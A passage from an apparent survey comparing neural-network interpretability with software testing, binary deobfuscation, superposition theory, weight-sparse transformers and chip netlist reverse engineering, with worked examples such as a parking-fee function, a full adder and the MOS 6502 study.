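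Tests can cover every branch of a program and still miss bugs, and no coverage measure reveals code that the programmer forgot to write. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) describes a similar problem in neural networks. If a driving network's training data contained no snow, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to snow, and a test set without snow can still reach full coverage. High coverage may then mean only that the test set has the same biases as the training set.

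### Distributions instead of thresholds

One reply to these criticisms is that researchers have been measuring coverage badly. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), which appeared at a conference in 2023, Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good criterion. Among other things, it should use the neurons' continuous outputs, take account of correlations between neurons and need no manually chosen settings. Their own criterion, neural coverage or NLC, was the only one that met all eight. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, it adds up the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons:

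$$\text{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so the score is higher when neurons' outputs vary more and when they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that this isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite still includes the original tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Starting with 5 and −5 gives a final score of 62.5, while starting with 10 and −10 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times,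 the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. The last layer contributed over 89% of the total score.

Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and colleagues compared criteria. Yuan and colleagues assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than a smaller set of slightly altered images that the network still classified correctly. Kim and colleagues tested this on 101 networks with artificially introduced faults. The altered images exposed 46 of the faults and the ordinary images exposed 44. This difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but it contradicts the assumed order. Kim and colleagues add that coverage and fault-finding differ even in ordinary software, where a single test that triggers a bug may cover very little code.

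### Language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on language models so far in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They applied seven coverage criteria to transformers, the newest of which was Llama-2, from 2023. For each model, they took 5,000 inputs that it classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. For example, when a model had to decide whether two questions were equivalent, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

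If coverage detects errors, the harmful changes should raise it much more than the harmless ones. In the decoder-only models, such as Llama-2, neuron boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and by 22.1 with the harmful ones. Across all models and criteria, the average difference was no more than about 0.3 points. The criteria were better at measuring variety, and in 30 of 33 cases they correctly ranked test sets by the number of classes the sets contained.

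Ren and colleagues also ran a fuzzing loop that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses and repeated words. They counted how many of 10,000 generated inputs changed the model's answer:

| Method | Inputs that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Random mutation | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
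| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough that it could be due to chance. Combining the three criteria produced 29% more failures than random mutation, a modest but real advantage. However, Ren and colleagues gave each method the same number of inputs rather than the same computing time, and measuring coverage takes extra time. They also didn't compare the criteria with a method that just picks varied inputs, so the advantage may come from variety alone. The failure count also doesn't measure how many distinct weaknesses the fuzzer found. Testers can't group these failures by stack trace, as they can with software crashes, because a network has no call stack.

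Newer criteria count directions in activation space instead of neurons. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, start with a small set of harmful prompts and find the directions $v_j$ along which the model's activations vary most. The score of a new prompt $x$ on each direction is

$$f_j(x) = v_j^\top\,(h(x) - \mu_0)$$

where $h(x)$ is the prompt's activation and $\mu_0$ is the average over the harmful prompts. Coverage then depends on how thoroughly a test suite activates these directions, separately and in combination. Wei and colleagues report that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) raise this coverage, while harmless or repetitive prompts don't, and that neuron-based criteria fail to make the distinction. But a type of harm that is missing from the initial prompts may not affect any of the chosen directions.

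Sparse autoencoder features are another natural unit to count. *Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage as the share of task-relevant features that a dataset activates, though it uses the measure to generate varied data, not to find failures. Its proof that the measure is exact depends on defining coverage in terms of those same features. Another autoencoder trained on the same model would have partly different features, so it could give a different coverage score. Nobody seems to have shown yet that selecting inputs by feature coverage finds failures better than random or varied selection.

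Coverage-guided fuzzing transfers only partly from programs to neural networks. The fuzzing loop works on networks and can find somewhat more failures than random mutation, but high coverage is much weaker evidence of thorough testing for a network than for a program.

### Testing without a known answer

The fuzzing experiments on networks also had to solve the oracle problem, because a network doesn't crash when it gives a wrong answer. They used two methods from software testing for programs whose correct output is unknown.

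In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several programs that should do the same job and compares the results. If two compilers turn the same valid source code into programs that behave differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug. DeepXplore compared similar networks, and TensorFuzz compared a network with its lower-precision copy. The method misses errors that all the versions share, which is a particular risk for networks trained on the same data.

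Metamorphic testing compares a system's outputs on related inputs. For `billable`, one extra hour of parking must either leave the result unchanged or increase it by one. A tester can check this without knowing the correct result for any stay. DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving cars, similarly transforms a photograph of the road and checks whether the predicted steering angle stays roughly the same. DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow to road photographs. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that DeepRoad revealed new faults without using any coverage measure.

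The tester has to choose relations that hold. Ren and colleagues ruled out swapping words because "I saw a man with a telescope" and "I saw a telescope with a man" mean different things. Relations for networks are also often approximate, since a driver might reasonably steer a little differently in snow.

Differential and metamorphic testing do work on neural networks. They need only inputs and outputs, so superposition and the choice of basis don't affect them. But a researcher who finds a wrong answer still has to locate its cause, for example by activation patching, whereas a program crash gives the address of the instruction that failed.

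## Is superposition a form of obfuscation?

Ordinary binaries are hard to read because compilers discard whatever the processor doesn't need. Some developers also make their programs hard to read on purpose, either to protect commercial software or to hide malware. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes this practice, called obfuscation, as transforming a program to make its structure more complex without changing what it does. Superposition makes neural networks hard to read too. If it works like obfuscation, the tools analysts use against obfuscated programs might suggest how to undo superposition.

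### False branches and scrambled order

An opaque predicate is a condition that always has the same outcome but looks as if it could go either way. A protected parking program might contain these lines:

```c
if (hours * (hours + 1) % 2 == 0)
    return billable(hours);
return 17 * hours;
```

One of any two consecutive integers is even, so their product is even and the last line never runs. An analyst can confirm this by symbolic execution, using a solver to prove that no value of `hours` makes the product odd. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) explains that once the analyst patches the jump, Ghidra automatically removes the useless condition and the false branch from the decompiled code.

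Control-flow flattening hides the order in which blocks run. It puts the blocks into a `switch` inside a loop, and a variable selects the next one:

```c
int state = 7, result;
while (1) switch (state) {
    case 7: result = 0;  state = (hours > 3) ? 2 : 9;  break;
    case 2: result = hours - 3;  state = 9;  break;
    case 9: return result;
}
```

This is `billable` again, but in the control-flow graph every block except the last now leads back to the `switch`. No single patch can undo this. A tool has to work out, often by symbolic execution, which values each block can assign to `state`, and then connect the blocks directly. Here the first block leads to block 2 if `hours` is above 3 and to block 9 otherwise, which restores the original `if`.

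Developers can also attack symbolic execution. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) notes that solvers struggle with complex arithmetic, and *How to Kill Symbolic Deobfuscation for Free* (2019) proposes protections that multiply the paths a tool must explore. For example, a program can copy an input byte by counting up to its value, which creates 256 possible paths instead of the single path of an ordinary copy.

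### Invented processors and disguised arithmetic

Virtualisation translates a function into the instruction set of an invented processor and adds an interpreter that runs the translated code. Suppose in this instruction set `A1` pushes the hours onto a stack, `5C` pushes the byte that follows it, and `E2` subtracts. The bytes `A1 5C 03 E2` then calculate the hours minus 3. A disassembler decodes only the interpreter and treats these four bytes as data. The analyst has no manual for the invented processor.

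One remedy is trace simplification. The analyst runs the program, records every instruction that the real processor executes, and removes those that only operate the interpreter. Taint tracking can help identify these, because fetching `A1` and finding the code that handles it don't depend on how many hours the driver parked. The remaining instructions are roughly "load 5, load 3, subtract". Each trace covers only one path, so the analyst needs another trace for a stay of two hours.

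Mixed Boolean-arithmetic disguises a calculation by combining ordinary arithmetic with operations on binary digits. A simple example is

$$x + y = (x \oplus y) + 2\,(x \wedge y)$$

XOR ($\oplus$) gives a 1 wherever the two digits differ, and AND ($\wedge$) gives a 1 wherever both are 1. In binary, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. Their XOR is 110, or 6, and their AND is 001, or 1, so the right-hand side is 6 + 2 · 1 = 8. XOR adds the digits without carrying, AND finds the places where a carry occurs, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left. The result contains another plus sign, so an obfuscator can apply the same rule repeatedly to make the expression arbitrarily long.

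Pattern rewriting reverses known rules of this kind, but fails on rules that aren't in its list. Program synthesis ignores the expression's form and evaluates it on a few inputs, such as (5, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 7), which give 8, 2 and 7. It then tries short expressions until one gives the same results, in this case $x + y$. QSynth, which *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* cites, combines this search with symbolic execution. *GPU-Accelerated Synthesis of Mixed-Boolean Arithmetic* (2026) runs the synthesis on graphics processors.

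Agreement on three inputs isn't a proof, but this particular rule is easy to prove. XOR and AND treat each binary digit separately, so it is enough to check four cases:

| $x$ | $y$ | $(x \oplus y) + 2\,(x \wedge y)$ | $x + y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

The two sides agree for every pair of digits, so they agree for all numbers. Expressions that multiply such terms together need other methods.

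### How well do the tools work?

*A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis* (Kim, Lee and Cho, 2026) presents a tool that simplifies traces of virtualised programs. The tool shortened the obfuscated programs by about 85% and fully restored the meaning of small ones. Larger programs may still leave the analyst with a lot of work. If virtualisation makes a trace a thousand times longer, an 85% reduction still leaves it 150 times its original length.

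Language models can undo some obfuscation without a special tool. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation* (2025), three models, including OpenAI's o1, restored a flattened function with no extra guidance. Grok 2 recovered the four calculations but attached three to the wrong conditions.

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* tested models on a much larger scale, using over two million obfuscated versions of 2,092 C and C++ programs. On heavily obfuscated code, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.9% for preserving the program's meaning, compared with 58.3% for ChatDEOB, a model trained specifically for deobfuscation. These percentages measure similarity to the original code, not how many programs the models restored correctly. The models are also out of date. *OASIF* (2026) uses a harder test, which counts how many instructions of a commercial virtual machine a model can work out without having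 seen them in training.

### Three features in two dimensions

Nobody designs superposition into a network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how it can arise in training. Their toy model squeezes a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature.

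Let the features be parking fees, bridge tolls and library fines, and let $h$ have only two numbers. The three directions can't all be perpendicular, but they can be 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate with three colours:

$$w_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2 \\ \sqrt{3}/2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2 \\ -\sqrt{3}/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

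The dot product of any two different directions is −1/2, so each active feature subtracts half its strength from the readings of the other two. Take $b = 0$ and a passage that mentions only parking fees, so $x = (1, 0, 0)$:

$$W^\top W x = (1,\ -\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12) \quad\longrightarrow\quad x' = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The interference is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and the model restores the list perfectly. If the passage also mentions bridge tolls, the result is wrong:

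$$W^\top W\,(1, 1, 0)^\top = (\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ -1) \quad\longrightarrow\quad x' = (\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ 0)$$

Both features are recovered at half strength. A weak feature can disappear. If parking fees have strength 1 and tolls 0.2, the readings are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, including the one for tolls.

If at least one of the three features is inactive, $h$ still contains enough information to recover their exact strengths. Subtracting the lowest reading from each of the others and multiplying by 2/3 gives the strengths. For example, the toll is (−0.3 + 0.6) · 2/3 = 0.2. The toy model has no layer that does this. But if all three features can be active, two different inputs can produce the same $h$. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, (1/3, 0, 0) and (1, 2/3, 2/3) both become the vector (1/3, 0), so no method can tell them apart from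 $h$ alone.

### Why rare features share space

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. Suppose that each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, because they then cancel out. Its average error is therefore

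$$0.5 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5\,p^2 + 1.5\,p^3$$

The model can instead give two features a dimension each and drop the third. With no bias, the error is 1 whenever the third feature is active, so the average error is $p$.

| Chance that a feature is active | Triangle | One feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift in trained models with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the model represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the model represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it arranged all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a model never gains from representing more features than it has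 dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which some features overlap and others are missing, from full representation, in which all are present.

How a network arranges features also depends on which ones occur together. If parking fees and overnight stays often appear in the same text, training tends to put their directions at right angles so that they don't interfere.

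### One location, several purposes

A network in superposition resembles an obfuscated program in that one location serves several purposes. Olah compares neurons that respond to unrelated things with strange memory layouts. Most bytes in an ordinary program hold a single value, partly because processors work on whole bytes. A program that used each bit for something unrelated would be much harder to follow. Similarly, in a virtualised program, the interpreter's code for subtraction performs every subtraction in the original program, whether it concerns hours or prices.

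Second, superposition and obfuscation may both conceal a simpler description. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network approximately simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at once. If so, researchers would have to recover the larger network, as an analyst recovers the program hidden behind a virtual machine. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find the larger network's neurons.

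The interpreter subtracts hours and prices in the same location but at different steps, so a trace records the two subtractions separately. In a network, however, one neuron can serve several features in the same calculation, and its output is a single number. Trace simplification therefore has no direct counterpart for networks.

Obfuscation also preserves the program's behaviour exactly, whereas overlapping features cause errors even when the network works as trained. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) refers to this loss in its title. A deobfuscated program is usually smaller than the obfuscated one, just as $x + y$ is shorter than its obfuscated form. Undoing superposition makes the description larger, because two numbers become three features, though each feature is easier to understand.

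An analyst who simplifies an obfuscated expression to $x + y$ can prove that the result is right, but there is no such test for a list of features. The obfuscated program was made from a simpler original, while the larger network that a model in superposition is thought to simulate is only a hypothesis. According to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), nobody has a good idea of how many features real models use. Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that the definition is slightly circular.

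*Toy Models of Superposition* is also cautious about applying its results to real networks. Its best evidence is that the toy model reproduces known observations, such as a mixture of clear and confusing neurons in one layer, but other explanations might fit these observations too. The paper suggests that the neat triangles and pentagons are partly peculiar to the toy model. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite more recent work on features that don't fit a single direction.

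Interpretability researchers have one advantage over people who reverse engineer obfuscated software. The maker of an obfuscator can study a new analysis tool and change the product to defeat it. Ordinary training doesn't adapt to interpretability research, so publishing a method that works on a network won't make it stop working.

### Calculating with overlapping features

Networks can compute with features in superposition without first separating them, which makes superposition a bigger problem than if it only affected storage. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it calculates more output features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. An exact calculation takes two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$,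 so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When features were rare, the network calculated useful approximations for more features than it had neurons, and every neuron helped calculate several of them.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) analysed the harder task of detecting every pair of active features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. For features that are 0 or 1, ReLU(parking + night − 1) is 1 only if both are present. Four features (parking, night, toll and fine) form six pairs, so this solution needs six neurons.

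Four neurons can do it less exactly. Each adds up a different group of three features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Parking and night occur together in two of the groups, one with toll and the other with fine, and the average of these two neurons indicates whether both are present:

| Active features | Neuron for parking, night, toll | Neuron for parking, night, fine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
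| Parking, night | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parking only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, toll | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last average should be 0. With many more neurons and random groups, few of the neurons for a given pair contain another active feature, so averaging makes the error small. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, but Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed can grow more slowly than the number of features, if only a few features are active at once. They also prove that the features can already overlap when they enter the layer. The proofs cover only features that are on or off, and they show how the number of neurons grows, not how many a real model would need.

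No single neuron here detects overnight parking, because the operation is spread across neurons that also do other things. Finding a combination of neurons that reads out the result is weak evidence that training put that combination there. Hänni and colleagues show that a wide enough layer with random weights already allows every pair of features to be read out approximately.

### Training networks to be readable

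The easiest way to avoid obfuscation is to compile the program without it, and the counterpart for networks is to train a model that uses less superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

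They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the network at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Performance dropped severely when they removed the circuit and kept the rest of the network.

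One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes, which are individual neurons or channels, and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

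The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without examples of the task.

A second circuit determines whether a list is nested, and so whether to close it with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Long nested lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. Using the mechanism to predict a failure on inputs outside the original task is close to what an analyst achieves by reading code.

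These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves its ability and readability, but the researchers haven't been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some superposition also remains, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. They also think more capable models may work in ways that have no simple description.

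*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model used for comparison.

A developer can compile the same source code with and without obfuscation and get two programs that behave identically, but a sparse network and an ordinary one trained on the same data may behave differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, which made the ordinary model much more likely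 to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

This evidence is promising but preliminary. It comes from one four-layer model and two tasks, and the effect was weaker on the second task. Training for sparsity is therefore partly like compiling without obfuscation. It can produce a readable network, but researchers still have to show that an existing network works the same way.

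## Is a chip's netlist a closer comparison than a program binary?

Unlike a binary, a transformer has no jumps, and all the neurons in a layer can compute at the same time. Digital chips are parallel too. Their logic gates, small circuits that each compute a simple function of a few bits, all operate at once. A netlist is a list of a chip's gates and the wires between them. Analysts can recover the netlist from a finished chip and use it to work out what the chip does, so their methods might suit neural networks better than methods for binaries do.

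### From chip to netlist

Chip designers write code in a language such as Verilog, with named modules and multi-bit numbers. A program called a synthesiser translates the code into gates, and other tools place the gates and draw the wires. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) describes how analysts work backwards from a finished chip. They dissolve its package, strip off its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then stitches the pictures together, identifies the gates and traces the wires.

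*SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers, reports that dust and uneven etching can introduce errors when analysts recover a netlist from a chip. Recovering an error-free netlist requires several copies of the chip. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are easier because a configuration file determines what they do, so analysts only have to decode that file.

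According to *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023), synthesis produces a netlist with no module boundaries and nothing to show which bits form a number or in what order. Meaningful names are usually gone too. The synthesiser may also merge logic from different modules or duplicate parts of the circuit, much as a compiler inlines functions.

### An adder in a list of gates

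Suppose a netlist contains these six gates:

```
n7  = XOR(n3, n5)
n14 = NAND(n9, n6)
n12 = AND(n3, n5)
n4  = AND(n7, n2)
n9  = XOR(n7, n2)
n8  = OR(n4, n12)
```

An analyst who traces `n8` and `n9` backward finds that both depend only on `n2`, `n3` and `n5`. These three wires have eight possible combinations of values, and the outputs depend only on how many of the wires are 1:

| Inputs that are 1 | n8 | n9 |
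|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

`n8` and `n9` form a two-digit binary number that counts the ones. Five of the gates therefore form a full adder, which adds three bits, and `n8` is the carry. The NAND gate only uses the adder's result.

A tool could also look for this arrangement of five gates, but it would miss an adder built from nine NAND gates. Comparing truth tables finds both, but the tool then has to match the inputs to those of the known circuit, as *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) points out. A full adder's inputs are interchangeable, but in general eight inputs can be ordered in 40,320 ways. For arithmetic circuits, Karadağ and colleagues note that the lowest bit of a number can affect many output bits through the carries, while the highest affects few, which helps match the inputs.

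HAL, a free tool released in 2019, automates much of this work. In *HAL* (2025), Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues want it to be for netlists what IDA and Ghidra are for software. One HAL plug-in finds additions, subtractions and counters, and uses a solver to verify each one. Another infers the bit order of registers from connected circuits where the order is known. *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (2023) uses HAL to rebuild a high-level description of an FPGA design, which commercial software then checks for equivalence with the source code. An analyst of an unknown chip has no source code to compare against, but can still use a solver to prove that a group of gates performs addition.

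### From flip-flops to registers

A flip-flop stores one bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. A parking machine might store the hours in eight flip-flops, but nothing in the netlist marks them as one register. DANA, a HAL plug-in that Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, introduced, finds such groups without looking at what the gates compute:

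1. It discards the logic between flip-flops and keeps only which flip-flops feed which.
2. It puts each flip-flop in its own group, then merges and splits groups by nine rules. One rule merges groups that receive data from the same groups, and another merges those with the same clock and control signals.
3. It applies every combination of two rules and lets the resulting groupings vote. Among groups with similar numbers of votes, it prefers those that leave few flip-flops in groups smaller than eight.
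4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 from the winning grouping until the result stops changing.

Analysts can also enter the register sizes they expect, such as 32 bits. Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine designs, each synthesised once for an FPGA and once for a custom chip. They measured purity, which falls when a group mixes bits from different registers, and normalised mutual information (NMI), which also falls when a register is split up. Both are 1 for a perfect result. These are some of the custom-chip results:

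| Design | NMI and purity | With expected sizes |
|---|---|---|
| DES, an encryption circuit | 0.84 and 0.48 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
| SHA-3, a hashing circuit | 0.67 and 0.99 | 0.92 and 0.99 |
| ibex, a 32-bit processor | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.97 and 0.96 |
| OpenTitan, a complete security chip | 0.90 and 0.91 | 0.89 and 0.91 |

The low purity for DES is less serious than it looks. DANA merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group, but it made the same merge in all 16 rounds of the encryption and identified the rounds themselves correctly.

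On OpenTitan, which has about 22,000 flip-flops, DANA took less than three minutes. Albartus and colleagues knew from public documentation that the chip contained the AES cipher, so they looked for connected registers of 128 and 256 bits. They found the cipher's key and data registers, and the chip's specification confirmed the result. Like Yona with Photoshop, they started with an expectation of what they would find and ignored nearly everything else.

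### State machines

Most chips also have control circuits that determine which operation comes next. A parking barrier, for example, might be closed, opening or open, and its next state depends on its current state and on whether a car is waiting. The outputs of the flip-flops that store the state therefore feed back into their inputs. Wallat and colleagues search the netlist for these loops by looking for strongly connected components, which are sets of gates in which every gate can reach every other. They then try all the states to find which states follow each one.

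This works only if the loop is small, since $n$ flip-flops have $2^n$ possible states. Klix and colleagues found a large loop in an iPhone 7 FPGA that controls the phone's vibrations. Most of the netlist was a single component of more than 5,000 gates, because control and data circuits fed into each other. They had to examine the control circuits by hand, but still recovered Apple's algorithm. The decoded netlist also had 36 wires with a missing end, which they repaired once they understood the surrounding circuit.

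Full automation is still some way off. Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all netlist algorithms assume an error-free netlist, and that few papers go beyond identifying modules to explain what a whole chip does. They could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because the others came with too little of their software or data.

### People and puzzles

Human judgement therefore remains important. In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) observed eight people solving a realistic task after 14 weeks of training, and compared them with one expert. Judging from the logs, the work seems to have three phases, and working memory (keeping several things in mind at once) seems to help people solve such problems efficiently. The second finding is tentative because there were only eight participants.

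Early in 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a complete neural network and asked readers to work out what it did. It then published a chip layout without labels but with some sample inputs and outputs. Solvers had to recover the netlist, understand the circuit and find the input that turned on an output called `success`. They could practise on a binary adder that came with its source code, netlist and layout. The chip puzzle was easier than reverse engineering an ordinary chip because the designers had arranged the circuit to give solvers clues to its purpose, and solvers could use the `success` output to check their answers. Submissions closed on 4 September.

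### A neuroscientist's view of a processor

A complete netlist doesn't help everyone who has one. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Visual6502, a separate group, had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, including 3,510 transistors, the switches that gates are made of. The reconstruction was accurate enough to simulate the chip starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

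Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation would look like because computer science courses teach it. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of gates. They wanted to see whether the methods would lead to anything like this description.

They first disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture:

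| Result | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.) The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". Perhaps only one of the games happened to need a certain operation while starting up.

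Neuroscientists also measure tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to certain brightness levels, although none of the five they present has a direct role in setting the brightness. These responses probably arose because the games' stages differed both in brightness and in what the processor was doing.

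The connectivity analysis covered the part of the chip with three of the registers and used an algorithm that groups transistors by their connections and positions. The algorithm found some meaningful groups, such as transistors that store bits and others that connect the registers to the rest of the chip. However, the groups didn't show how the chip executes an instruction, and a neuroscientist might have mistaken them for different types of transistor, when the chip physically has only one type.

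Other methods gave similarly partial results:

- Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but larger sets were far from independent.
- The average activity of whole regions had rhythms much like those of a brain, which were by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, found some real influences. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers. (The accumulator is the register that holds results.)
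- A method that describes all the activity as a sum of six patterns found the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but they explain little about how the processor handles information.

### What the failure means for networks

Analysts of the iPhone chip also started from a netlist and succeeded with different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that processors are impossible to understand from their wiring. The analysts knew what each gate computes, searched for likely structures such as adders and registers, and ran the circuit on inputs they understood. Jonas and Kording similarly write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them, and that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was executing.

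The choice of behaviours also made the test harder. Donkey Kong is a program in the game's memory, and the chip would run any other program with the same transistors. Similarly, the interpreter of a virtualised program does not contain that program's own rules, such as a parking tariff. A trained network's weights contain both general machinery and what the network has learned about particular subjects, so a component that matters for only one behaviour is more plausible in a network than in a processor.

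Circuit research on neural networks also differs from the methods that failed on the chip. Wang and colleagues came close to isolating one computation by changing only the names in a sentence. Jonas and Kording could not do this with whole video games as the behaviors they studied.

Other interpretability methods are harder to defend. Ablating a component is the same kind of experiment as disabling a transistor. A feature label based on the text that activates the feature resembles a tuning curve, and can be wrong for the same reason. Sparse autoencoders describe activity as a sum of parts, as the method with six patterns does, but they use many more parts. Researchers can test each part by changing it, but finding one that matches a known concept doesn't explain the computation. Jonas and Kording recommend trying such methods on systems that people already understand, which is also good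 advice for interpretability.

### How far the comparison goes

In several ways a transformer is more like a netlist than a binary. Both are flat descriptions of many simple units that work in parallel and come in only a few kinds. Analysts of both mostly follow data from one unit to the next. The parts they want to find, such as a register in a netlist or a feature in a transformer, are usually unlabeled groups of units.

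But the adder was easy to recognise because its wires carry only 0 or 1 and its outputs depend on only three inputs. A neuron in GPT-2's MLP has 768 inputs. Even if each could only be 0 or 1, its truth table would have more than $10^{231}$ rows, and the inputs actually vary continuously. Researchers can calculate a neuron's output exactly for any input, but they can't list all its outputs in a table and match that table against a library, except in networks built from logic gates. The chip analyst can also expect to find adders and registers, because people designed the circuit.

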